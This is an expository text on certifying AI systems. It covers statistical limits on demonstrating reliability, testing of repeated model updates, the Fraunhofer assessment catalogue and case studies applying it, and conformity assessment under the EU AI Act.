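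Dividing 3 by the failure-rate limit gives the approximate minimum number of trials, which is enough only if none fails. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) calls this shortcut the rule of three. With one failure, the number rises to about 4,740. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials on average is ten times better than required, but it still has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in the first 2,995.

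Lowering the limit tenfold requires ten times as many trials. The maker of the robot arm claimed that at most one movement in a billion would be dangerous. To support that claim, the arm would have to make three billion movements without a dangerous one, which would take about 820 years at 10,000 movements a day. A thousand arms could do it in ten months, but they would have to be tested under realistic conditions, with people close by.

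Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example is a system with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, a typical target in aviation. The expected wait for the first failure is over 1.1 million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

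One workaround they examined is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment with 27 versions and a million test inputs, shared failures were far more common than independence would predict. Showing that shared failures are rare enough would take about as long as testing the whole system. There is even less reason to assume that neural networks trained on the same photographs fail independently.

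Another way is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing is enough. An image classifier can run through stored photographs even faster. Testing is then limited by the supply of photographs, since the developer would need billions of fresh, correctly labelled ones.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. Suppose an observer knows only that a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the observer should put the probability that it survives another *t* hours at *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million.

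An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can be more confident, and a certifier might hope that strict requirements for the development process provide that reason. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all *n* of its previous uses, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product isn't reliable enough. This is a serious problem for a tiered catalogue, because higher tiers usually require more care and more documents, which may well improve the product but can't replace the missing measurement.

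A more promising approach is to make the system depend less on the learned part. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines proof with sampling, so testers only have to sample the inputs that the proof doesn't cover. There is no such proof for the network that recognises a scratch or a hand, but one is possible for a few lines of ordinary code that cap the speed of the arm. If the cap is low enough, a rare mistake by the network does less harm.

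Random samples also don't measure the risk of deliberate attacks, as Nessler and colleagues accept, and taking more samples won't help. The software that checks invoices may be wrong on one ordinary invoice in 1,000, but a fraudster can keep changing an invoice until it gets through. For such attacks, Schweighofer and colleagues require a separate assessment, in which the developer lists the possible attacks and defences and tries current attack methods on the model.

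### Monitoring and repeated tests

The developer could base the alarm required after certification on measured accuracy, but then someone would have to inspect parts by hand, which is the work the factory bought the software to avoid. The alternative, which Schweighofer and colleagues suggest, is to monitor the inputs. If *p* is the distribution of inputs at the time of the test and *q* the distribution now, then

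| error under *p* − error under *q* | ≤ *d*(*p*, *q*)

The distance *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities that *p* and *q* assign to any set of inputs. If one part in ten now comes from a new supplier and looks like nothing in the old domain, *d* is 0.1 and an error rate of 4% can rise to at most 14%. The rate may not rise at all, so after an alarm the developer should check the model on a small labelled sample.

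For photographs, *d* is hard to estimate. The bound also assumes that the right answer for a given photograph stays the same. If a customer who used to accept marks of up to two millimetres now rejects any over one, the photographs look the same as before and no alarm goes off, but the model is wrong more often.

If performance has dropped, the obvious remedy is to retrain the model. Retraining on dull steel may worsen its performance on shiny steel, so the new test has to cover both. In 2023, Nessler and colleagues thought a small number of controlled updates might be acceptable between assessments. Schweighofer and colleagues, who want every version tested, warn that repeating the 5% test is not enough, because each repetition gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulated a search through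 100 candidate updates, all slightly worse than the limit allowed. Uncorrected 5% tests let a harmful update through in 97.5% of the runs, and the Bonferroni correction cut this to 3.0%.

Schweighofer and colleagues propose two procedures that use the order of the updates. In fixed-sequence testing, every version is tested at the full 5% level, but after the first failure no later version can pass. This is harsh, because a developer whose versions all have a true accuracy of 94% would typically fail by the second or third test if each test used 200 examples.

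The fallback procedure divides the 5% among the planned updates. If a version passes, its level is added to the next version's share, and if it fails, that level is lost. With five updates and equal shares, a series might go like this:

| Update | Significance level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Pass |
| 2 | 1% + 1% = 2% | Pass |
| 3 | 2% + 1% = 3% | Fail |
| 4 | 1% | Pass |
| 5 | 1% + 1% = 2% | Pass |

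The chance of one or more false passes in the whole series stays at or below 5%, and a failed test doesn't end the series. However, the developer must divide the 5% among the updates in advance. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes shares that shrink with the square of the update's number, so their sum never exceeds 5%, however many updates follow. Under that schedule, with nothing carried over, a firm that updates every week would test its 52nd version at a level of about 0.001%. To support a failure rate below one in 1,000, it would then need about 11,400 trials without a failure, instead of the 3,000 needed at 5%. Few firms could collect that many fresh, labelled examples every week.

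Reusing the old examples is cheaper. *TAME* (2026) shows that a developer can do so for a limited time if it learns only whether each version passed, not the score, and accepts a wider margin of error. Auditors also have to avoid checking the results too early. In simulations for *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), a tester who recalculated an ordinary confidence bound after every five samples, and stopped as soon as it looked good enough, approved 33% of updates that were exactly at the limit, instead of the intended 5%. Auditors can avoid this by fixing the sample size beforehand or by using statistical methods designed for continuous checking.

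Schweighofer and colleagues present their procedures as a possible approach that still needs research. One difficulty is that developers often retrain a model because its inputs have changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that earlier methods for testing a series of updates control errors only if the data distribution stays the same. The auditor therefore needs new samples from the factory as it is now, and may first have to ask the developer to rewrite the domain definition.

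## Fraunhofer's assessment catalogue and the attempts to use it

The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published a catalogue for assessing AI systems in July 2021, a few months after TÜV AUSTRIA's white paper, and an English translation in January 2023. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is meant for both developers building a system and auditors examining one. Anyone can read the whole catalogue, whereas TÜV AUSTRIA keeps the auditors' part of its own confidential. Outsiders can therefore try Fraunhofer's catalogue on a real system and publish the results.

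### Six ratings instead of one level

An assessment starts with a profile of the system's purpose, the setting in which people will use it, and its parts. The profile separates the learned model from the software around it. In the scratch sorter, the model is the trained network, and the software around it includes the ordinary code that opens the scrap bin.

The next step, the protection requirements analysis, rates those requirements as low, medium or high on six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control (whether people can still steer or overrule the system), transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Dimensions with a low rating need no further analysis. The assessor divides each remaining dimension into risk areas. Reliability has five: performance on ordinary inputs, robustness to disturbed inputs, catching the model's errors, estimating its uncertainty, and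 "control of dynamics" (changes once the system is in use).

Each risk area then goes through four steps. For the robustness of the scratch sorter, they might look like this:

1. **Risk analysis and objectives.** New lamps could make the sorter miss scratches, so the objective is that it works under every lamp the factory uses.
2. **Criteria.** It must find at least 95% of scratches under each lamp.
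3. **Measures.** The developer documents what it did about the data, the model, the surrounding software and daily operation. For example, it photographed parts under each lamp and added a light sensor that stops the belt.
4. **Overall assessment.** The assessor judges whether the measures achieve the objective.

After summarising each dimension, the assessor compares them, because a measure that improves one can worsen another. For example, checking whether a system works equally well for old and young people requires data about their age, which raises data protection concerns.

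TÜV AUSTRIA assigns a single level, the maximum over all kinds of harm, while Fraunhofer's assessor keeps the six ratings separate. Poretschkin and colleagues contrast software that analyses job applications with image recognition that checks car bodies. Suppose the first rates high on fairness and low on safety, and the second the reverse, because a missed fault could weaken the car. A single level would be "high" for both. With separate ratings, auditors know to look for discrimination in the first and missed faults in the second, and readers can see why each system needed a strict assessment.

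Separate ratings make assessments harder to compare. Three ratings on six dimensions allow 3⁶ = 729 different profiles, so a buyer often can't say which of two systems faced the stricter assessment. Mistakes also matter more, because wrongly rating fairness as low removes it from the assessment. Under a single level set by the highest rating, the same mistake would change nothing if safety were rated high.

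The six dimensions do not distinguish between all systems either. The invoice checker and the robot arm, which share a level at TÜV AUSTRIA, would probably both rate high on safety and security, because that dimension covers financial damage as well as injury. The assessor would distinguish them only in the risk areas, one of which is functional safety.

### A film installation judged from its documents

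*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) describes an attempt to certify the emotion recognition component of *RIOT*, an installation by the artist Karen Palmer. A visitor watches a film set in a riot while a webcam photographs their face at intervals. The component recognises an emotion from the picture, and the film continues according to that emotion. The researchers chose this component because its software, EmoPy, is open source, small and fairly well documented, and because the EU AI Act can class emotion recognition as high-risk.

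EmoPy's developers had stopped working on it years earlier, although the lead developer answered some questions. For the rest, the assessors treated code repositories, articles, a talk and a video as the system's documentation. Nobody had disclosed which trained model the installation used, so the assessors assumed that it used EmoPy's standard network and recognised four emotions: anger, fear, calm and surprise. They assessed its performance from the developers' published tables of right and wrong answers.

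Their protection requirements analysis gave these ratings:

| Dimension | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Medium | Uses images of faces, but has limited impact on people's rights |
| Autonomy and control | Medium | Influences the visitor's perception for the length of the film |
| Transparency | Low | A lack of it hardly affects safety or usefulness |
| Reliability | Medium | Mistakes spoil the experience but do no major harm |
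| Safety and security | Low | No risk of injury or significant financial damage |
| Data protection | Medium | Uses live images of faces, though not especially sensitive data |

The reasons for the ratings concern how bad a failure would be and include no estimate of how likely it is, so in practice this was a severity scale like TÜV AUSTRIA's. A single rating for the whole system would have been medium. Because each dimension was rated separately, the assessors did not have to analyse two of the six.

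One of those two was transparency, and it is questionable whether dropping it saved work. Autischer and colleagues left it out because visitors to an art installation hardly need to know how the software works. But transparency in Fraunhofer's catalogue includes a risk area called auditability, and they then found that incomplete documentation was one of the main obstacles to certifying the installation. A single transparency rating can't express both how little transparency matters to the public and how hard the system is to audit.

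They analysed reliability and fairness, two of the four dimensions rated medium. On reliability, they judged that the system performed well enough within its defined scope but lacked complete documentation and robustness tests, and that it could be certified if both were improved. On fairness, they found too little analysis of possible bias, no clear measures and no defined groups to compare. They concluded that the system could not be certified on fairness without significant further work.

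In an ordinary audit, the developer would respond to such findings with new tests or better documents. Nobody could do that here, so the result was a failure. The study is therefore a poor guide to how many commercial systems would pass, but it is realistic for old software that a company still uses after its developers have left.

Autischer and colleagues praised the catalogue's detail and its clear distinction between the model and the system around it, but found it cumbersome and time-consuming. Some questions were nearly duplicates, and the catalogue gave little guidance on how to answer them. The assessment relies on documents and never directly examines code. This helps firms that want to keep their code secret, but makes the catalogue almost useless for a project that consists only of code. The assessors thought a catalogue from five national audit offices might be quicker to use because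 it groups related questions, though it gives less step-by-step help and so requires more expertise.

### The same system, rebuilt and tested

In the next study, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried to repair the faults. They rebuilt the old network as a baseline, tested it, built an improved version and repeated the catalogue's assessment on it.

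The improved network has more than 300,000 parameters, compared with about 1,700 in the baseline. The team added a third collection of faces to the two in the old training data, for a total of 23,630 original images. It then made about ten altered versions of each image to imitate conditions such as poor light, blur, headscarves and caps. The old data didn't include people's race, gender or age, so the team used FairFace, itself a learned model, to estimate them and compare groups.

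| Measure | Rebuilt old model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women / men | Not reported | 69.78% / 66.22% |
| Accuracy for Caucasian / Asian / African-American faces | Not reported | nearly 70% / 67% / 62% |
| Accuracy for ages 0–69 / 70 and over | Not reported | over 68% / 45.61% |
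| Accuracy on blurred images | Not reported | 54.89% |

The accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable. The first comes from validation data, which the team also used to guide training, and the second from test data. The images differ too, because the team had enlarged the collection and halved the number of calm faces. Some of the 14-point gain may therefore come from easier images. Every original image also had several altered copies, and Autischer and colleagues don't say whether they kept all versions of a face together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the test score is too high, for the same reason as in the chest X-ray case.

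The baseline is also in some doubt. In 2025 the same researchers described the original network as having about 15,600 adjustable parameters, roughly nine times as many as their reconstruction. They accept that the rebuilt model may behave differently in unusual cases, but argue that this doesn't matter for a study of the certification process. That is reasonable, but the difference weakens any claim about how much the original system improved.

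### What the tests revealed

Autischer and colleagues regard the old model's low confidence as their main discovery. For each image, the model gives a probability *p*ᵢ to each of the four emotions, and its confidence is the largest of the four. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads the probabilities:

entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Entropy is highest when all four probabilities are 25%, at ln 4, or about 1.386. The old model had a confidence of 27% and an entropy of 1.38, so its probabilities were almost equal. The accuracy figures had not revealed this, and the team concluded that nobody could depend on such a model.

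The low confidence may have a less alarming explanation. The old model was trained with a loss that depends only on the relative sizes of its four outputs, so outputs of (0.1, 0, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 0, 0) would have the same loss. But the usual formula for turning outputs into probabilities gives a confidence of 27% for the first and more than 99.9% for the second. If the testers used that formula, the low confidence could be a side effect of the training method, and would be little evidence of how often the model is wrong. It would still be a fault in a product that displayed the confidence to users or relied on it to reject doubtful cases.

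Greater confidence is not an improvement in itself. A model that is always 100% confident has an entropy of zero even if every answer is wrong. What matters is calibration, meaning that the model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Autischer and colleagues report no calibration error, but the averages permit a rough check:

old model: 27% − 53.9% ≈ −27 points

improved model: 78.7% − 68.2% = +10.5 points

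The gap is smaller than before, but the old model's confidence was too low and the new model's is too high. Overconfidence is usually more dangerous because users get no warning. The catalogue has a risk area for uncertainty, and an independent auditor would have had good reason to record a nonconformity there.

The tests also changed the assessors' verdict on the old model's accuracy. In 2025 they had read the published results and judged the performance good enough. In 2026 they applied a minimum of 60%, and the rebuilt old model fell six points short. They don't explain how they arrived at 60%. With no threshold fixed in advance, they judged the same level of performance acceptable in one assessment and inadequate in the next.

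The documents had already shown a gap on fairness, and the tests showed how large it was. The old training data consisted largely of Caucasian and middle-aged faces, though it was fairly balanced between men and women. None of the altered images imitated head coverings. For the improved model, the largest difference in accuracy between racial groups was 7.85 percentage points, which the team considered acceptable. There are no results by group for the old model, so it is unclear whether the new data reduced these differences.

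The result for people aged 70 and over is harder to accept. The model is wrong about more than half of them, and its accuracy is more than 22 points lower than for younger people. Autischer and colleagues say that they couldn't find more pictures of old people, that the installation isn't mainly for them, and that the problem would have to be solved before the model could be certified for other uses. These are fair reasons for a restricted certificate, but the final assessment describes the gaps as acceptable across all tested categories and passes the model on fairness. This verdict looks too generous, because an auditor could have excluded older visitors from the application domain or recorded a nonconformity, and the assessment did neither.

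### How far the pass can be trusted

The improved model passed on reliability and fairness, two of the six dimensions. For lack of time, the team did not assess two others that also had medium ratings, data protection and "autonomy and control". This omission affects the result because the dimensions interact. To meet the fairness requirements, the team labelled thousands of faces by race, gender and age, which a data protection assessment should examine.

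The assessors had also built the model, and they acknowledge that an independent third party would have provided additional validation. Their choices on the accuracy threshold, the racial gap and older visitors all favoured a pass. There is no sign of bad faith, and they published the unfavourable numbers along with their code. But the results show how much the catalogue leaves to judgement, and a developer assessing its own product has an interest in exercising that judgement in its own favour.

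Neither study reports the hours of work, so a firm can't estimate the cost from them. The first was laborious even though it covered only two dimensions of a small program with one task. The second is somewhat encouraging, because the team produced much of the documentation just by answering the catalogue's questions during development. Autischer and colleagues recommend the catalogue as a development tool and as preparation for a formal assessment, but say that passing it doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act. Two of the three researchers work at Know Center, an Austrian research company that has since created its own AI seal, with award rules in its *Trustworthy AI Prüfungsrichtlinie* (2026).

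### A bank's recommender system

A Canadian pilot in 2023 tested a different scheme on a system in commercial use, with developers who could answer questions. ATB Financial, a bank in Alberta, had built Next Best Conversation, software that suggests topics for staff to discuss with customers. According to the Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024), the accounting firm EY assessed the bank's management of AI against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, assessed the software against its own scheme. In *Context-specific certification of AI systems*, Brogle, Kallina and colleagues (2025) present a pilot in the financial industry, almost certainly this one, since two of them had led the institute. They argue for third-party certification of individual systems until legislation catches up.

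The institute first adapted its questions to banking and to this use. ATB then supplied answers and documents, and the institute asked for more where necessary and scored the evidence after a deadline. Because the software had little power to act and posed a low risk, the institute adjusted the scores the software needed to reach. About five of roughly 100 questions needed to be changed or removed. The Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* reports that the software received a provisional certificate.

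The institute was not fully independent. It wrote the scheme and also acted as assessor. ATB was one of its members and had developed its approach to responsible AI with the institute's support. The institute did not coach the bank during the pilot, but it had no formal auditor and relied on its own staff, advisers and, for technical tests, a partner company. The Standards Council recommended trained assessors for the next attempt.

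The Standards Council also learned that gathering evidence took a good deal of work, even for an established firm with well-developed controls, and that ATB's staff had other priorities. A certificate for one recommender does not cover the bank's other AI models, and for EY and the bank, the hardest part of the management audit was establishing whether they had a complete list of those models, because some are inside purchased software or in departments that don't think of their work as AI.

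### A certification scheme in Jira

Long catalogues also make record-keeping difficult, because somebody has to link each requirement to its evidence and keep the links up to date. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a scheme that puts its catalogue into Jira, a program software teams use to track tasks. They developed the scheme with the Swiss certification company CertX from 38 standards, laws and guidelines, including Fraunhofer's catalogue.

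The scheme states objectives and, for each one, several "means of compliance", each of which can be a process, a document or a technical test. One objective, for instance, is to define performance metrics. To meet it, the applicant chooses metrics for each task, states the expected results on the training, validation and test data, and justifies the choice. The applicant also proposes a risk level for its system (minimal, limited or high), which the certifier checks. In Jira, every objective is an entry with its means of compliance beneath it, labelled by risk level, phase of development and approval status. The certifier copies the project for each new client, and Jira records every change.

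| Subject | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |

The scheme has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance in total, only six of them on safety. Some reliability tests also bear on safety, which reduces the imbalance, but the scheme still gives little coverage to safety, the subject that usually puts a system in a high tier. Fairness and data privacy had not yet been added. Forster and colleagues began with reliability and transparency because those were easier to automate, and they point out that there are no generally accepted metrics for fairness.

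A second part of the scheme could make re-assessment cheaper. Programs monitor the model's code and data, and any change automatically starts new training and a new round of tests. For a firm that retrains every week, this would automate much of the work of follow-up audits. But it wouldn't supply the fresh test examples that repeated testing requires, and a person would still have to judge the means of compliance that consist of documents or processes.

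Forster and colleagues tried their methods on two systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. They say the trials show the scheme is effective, but they give no verdicts, faults or costs for either system. The trials show that the tools can run on real models, but not whether the scheme would stop a bad one.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has the same weakness, because the research team tested its own framework. The team applied it to a company's document-tagging tool and a government agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed experts. It reports early evidence that the framework is sound and usable. In every trial except EY's audit of the bank and the 2025 study of *RIOT*, which ended in failure, the assessors had designed either the scheme or the system.

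### MISSION KI's standard for low-risk systems

Germany's MISSION KI, a federal project that ran from May 2023 to December 2025, turned this work into a voluntary quality standard for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. Fraunhofer IAIS was a partner, and the OECD's *MISSION KI* page lists its catalogue as one of three main sources. The standard keeps the idea of six dimensions, with some changes to the list, and begins with a similar analysis that rates protection needs as low, moderate or high. Software that distributes electricity, for example, may need little attention to discrimination but much more to transparency, so that operators can check its decisions. Reliability is always assessed, so one wrong rating cannot remove the most basic question. The standard adds grades from A to D and a fixed pass rule. A criterion with a high protection need requires an A, whereas the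 assessors of *RIOT* had to decide for themselves what was good enough.

The fixed rule makes verdicts easier to compare, provided assessors award the grades consistently. The assessment need not be independent, because providers can grade their own systems and external validation is optional. VDE, a German technology association that co-wrote the standard, advertises help with evaluations in *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026). A result applies only to the version assessed. It becomes invalid if the system's purpose changes, if the provider significantly modifies the system, or if outside conditions shift, for instance because the incoming data drifts. A provider that assessed its own system would also have to notice the drift and withdraw the result.

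## The EU AI Act: tiers fixed by law

MISSION KI's standard covers only systems for which the EU's AI Act does not require a conformity assessment. The Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to show that the system meets legal requirements before selling it or putting it into use. The provider is the firm that develops the system and markets it under its own name. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote parts of these rules and postponed their start to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

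The Act has four classes. The top class consists of banned practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, software that makes realistic nude images of identifiable people without their consent. High-risk systems come next. The third class covers systems subject to disclosure rules, such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are talking to a machine. Hardly any of the Act's rules apply to the remaining systems, which include most industrial software. General-purpose models, on which many chatbots run, have separate rules.

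Like Germany's Data Ethics Commission, Article 3 of the Act treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, reproduces the article with the latest changes. Legislators judged whole kinds of use in advance and listed them by tier, rather than requiring estimates of probability and severity for each product. A provider therefore can't reach a lower tier just by claiming that its system rarely fails. However, the lists are coarse and leave out some dangerous systems.

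### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk under Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Under employment, for example, the list includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so a program that ranks applicants is high-risk regardless of the employer's size.

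Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also either perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work. A program that copies applicants' details into a standard form would probably qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so a program that ranks the applicants would not qualify.

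The provider decides whether the exemption applies, and firms are often unsure how to classify their systems. A provider that relies on the exemption must record its reasoning before the system goes on sale, show the record to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register, because without it the authorities would have no easy way of knowing that there was a decision to check.

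The other way into the high-risk class is through products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product law must require a third-party conformity assessment.

The European Union redefined "safety component" in 2026. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety doesn't count. The scratch sorter, which was at the bottom of TÜV AUSTRIA's scale, is therefore outside the high-risk class.

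A wrong output from the robot arm could injure someone, so the first condition holds. The second depends on the EU's Machinery Regulation, which requires an outside assessment only for certain kinds of machinery. These include components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions" (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, 2026). A learned camera system that stops the arm when a hand comes near might fall under this entry, if a network that no longer changes after training counts as self-evolving. The software that decides which part to lift has no safety function, so this entry doesn't cover it. Unless another entry covers the arm, it isn't high-risk under the Act, although TÜV AUSTRIA would put it at CL 3. The invoice checker, also CL 3, is on neither of the Act's lists.

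Even a high-risk arm no longer has to meet the Act's own requirements directly. The amendment moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, a group of product laws that already covered vehicles and aircraft. AI systems in this group follow the AI rules in their sector's law. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, object to the second condition. Most product laws are older than the AI Act, and their lists reflect how dangerous a product was without a learned component. Adding one can make the product riskier without moving it into the high-risk class. They also found a gap in medical device law that the amendment did not close. Makers of most custom-made devices can do without a notified body, even when the device belongs to a dangerous category. Custom-made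 software that advises doctors on treatment can therefore fall outside the high-risk class even if bad advice could kill the patient.

### What Articles 9 to 15 require

TÜV AUSTRIA's requirements accumulate from level to level, whereas the AI Act applies the same seven articles to every high-risk system, except systems whose rules come from sector law.

| Article | What the provider must do | Example: software that ranks job applicants |
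|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life; test against measures and thresholds set beforehand | Set a limit on how much more often the software may overlook suitable women than suitable men |
| 10. Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data; examine them for bias | Check whether past hiring decisions, used as labels, favoured younger people |
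| 11. Technical documentation | Describe the design, data and tests before sale, and keep the description up to date | Explain which parts of an application the model uses |
| 12. Record-keeping | Build in automatic logs | Record which version ranked which applicants |
| 13. Information for users | State the purpose, accuracy and known limits | Warn that the tests covered only office jobs |
| 14. Human oversight | Enable people to understand, overrule and stop the system | Let a recruiter reorder the list or ignore it |
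| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each | Resist applicants who hide keywords in white text |

The provider also needs a quality management system (Article 17), which covers how the firm organises its work, and a plan for monitoring the product after sale (Article 72).

The Act sets no figures for accuracy or any other performance measure, so it only partly resolves Nessler and colleagues' complaint about the draft. Article 9 does require the provider to set thresholds before testing, which the assessors of *RIOT* had failed to do. But the provider chooses the thresholds, and they need only suit the system's purpose. Until harmonised standards narrow the choice, a lenient provider and a strict one can both formally comply.

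The amendment eased one conflict between these requirements and data protection law. Testing a system for racial bias usually requires data about race, which EU law tightly restricts. A new Article 4a allows a provider to use such data if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Only authorised people may access the data, and the provider must delete it after correcting the bias.

### Article 43 and the choice of assessor

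Because the requirements are the same for almost everyone, the practical difference between high-risk systems is who checks them. A provider can work through Article 43 in this order:

1. If one of the product laws in Section A of Annex I covers the system, the provider follows the procedure in that law and adds the AI requirements to it. Since the amendment, this applies even if the system also has a use listed in Annex III.
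2. If no such law applies and the system is biometric, the provider may assess itself under Annex VI or go to a notified body under Annex VII. It has this choice only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise it must go to a notified body.
3. If the use belongs to one of the other seven areas of Annex III, the provider assesses itself under Annex VI.

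Under Annex VI, the provider checks its quality management system against Article 17 and the technical documentation against the requirements in the table. It also confirms that it developed the system as documented and will monitor it as documented. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the sign of compliance with EU product rules. This is first-party assessment in Carnahan and Phelps's terms, and nobody issues a certificate. Most Annex III systems follow this procedure, including software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or assesses benefit claims.

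The emotion recognition in *RIOT* would fall under step 2, since it reads emotions from faces. Autischer and colleagues called their second study self-certification, but the provider of such a system could assess itself only by following harmonised standards in full. But if the EU has published a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part, according to *Article 43* as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

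Two kinds of biometric system have a different assessor. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body. If the developer of a general-purpose model builds a biometric system on that model, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, is now responsible for any third-party assessment. The Commission passes the work to a notified body, which the developer pays directly.

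Some product laws complicate step 1 by letting manufacturers avoid outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. This is the normal route for toys. On a strict reading of Article 6, AI in such products would never be high-risk, since outside assessment is not compulsory. Jacobs and colleagues argued against this reading. Article 43 lets manufacturers of high-risk products avoid outside assessment only if they also follow harmonised standards for all the AI requirements, and that rule would be pointless if these products were never high-risk. A recital in the amendment supports their argument by describing products that contain a high-risk system but whose manufacturers can still avoid outside assessment.

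Their main objection to step 1 was about what the assessor examines. Under many product laws, a notified body examines the product but never audits how the firm manages its work. That may be enough for a pressure vessel, but it reveals little about software that the firm will keep retraining. The Commission's proposal for the amendment added an audit of the quality management system but dropped the notified body's powers over the technical documentation, so in some cases nobody would have had to examine the AI system itself.

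Jacobs and colleagues wrote before the amendment was final, and the new Article 43(3) meets both criticisms. It requires the management system audit, keeps the document examination, and adds audits after approval. But it doesn't make clear who audits the management system of a manufacturer that takes the shortcut and so has no notified body.

### What a notified body examines

In the full third-party procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body assesses the provider's quality management system, which may cover several AI systems, and then examines the technical documentation of the particular system. This combines a company audit of the kind ISO/IEC 42001 provides for with a product audit like TÜV AUSTRIA's.

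The provider chooses the notified body but must declare that it hasn't lodged the same application with another. This prevents a provider from applying to several bodies at once and using the most favourable verdict, which would have the same effect as repeating a statistical test until the model passes.

Where relevant, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can demand further evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out its own. It can request access to the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means, and it must give reasons for the request.

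This order protects trade secrets and does little to hinder the detection of many faults. The duplicates, missing groups and leaks that Schweighofer and colleagues found in their audits are visible in the data. It hinders security testing more, because some of the strongest attacks use the model's parameters. A notified body that can only send inputs and read outputs may underestimate what a thief with a copy of the model could do.

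If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, possibly with conditions. If it fails, the notified body refuses the certificate and gives detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the notified body must explain what was wrong with it, and the provider must retrain the model before applying again.

After approval, the notified body periodically audits the management system, has access to the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems, and may retest certified systems. Annex VII sets no interval for these audits, whereas TÜV AUSTRIA requires one every year.

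Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, certificates also expire after at most five years for regulated products and four for the uses in Annex III, and a provider can renew them only after a re-assessment. If the system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault in time.

Self-assessment under Annex VI produces no certificate that could expire. An unchanged hiring program could stay in use for ten years after one self-assessment, even as the jobs and applicants change. Its provider has to monitor performance and might notice the drift, but no outside review is due on any fixed date.

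### When a retrained model needs a new assessment

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The definition in Article 3 has the following structure:

substantial modification = not planned in the initial assessment AND (compliance affected OR intended purpose changed)

The exception for planned changes matters most for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

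Suppose the provider of the hiring software includes a plan for updates in its first assessment. Every three months, it will retrain the same type of model on recent applications for office jobs in Austria. It will release a new version only if the model passes two checks on a fresh sample. The model must find at least 85% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters would invite, and this share may differ by no more than three percentage points between men and women.

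In spring, the retrained model detects 88% of them, with a gap of two points. The plan covers this kind of retraining and the results are within its limits, so the provider can release the new version without another conformity assessment.

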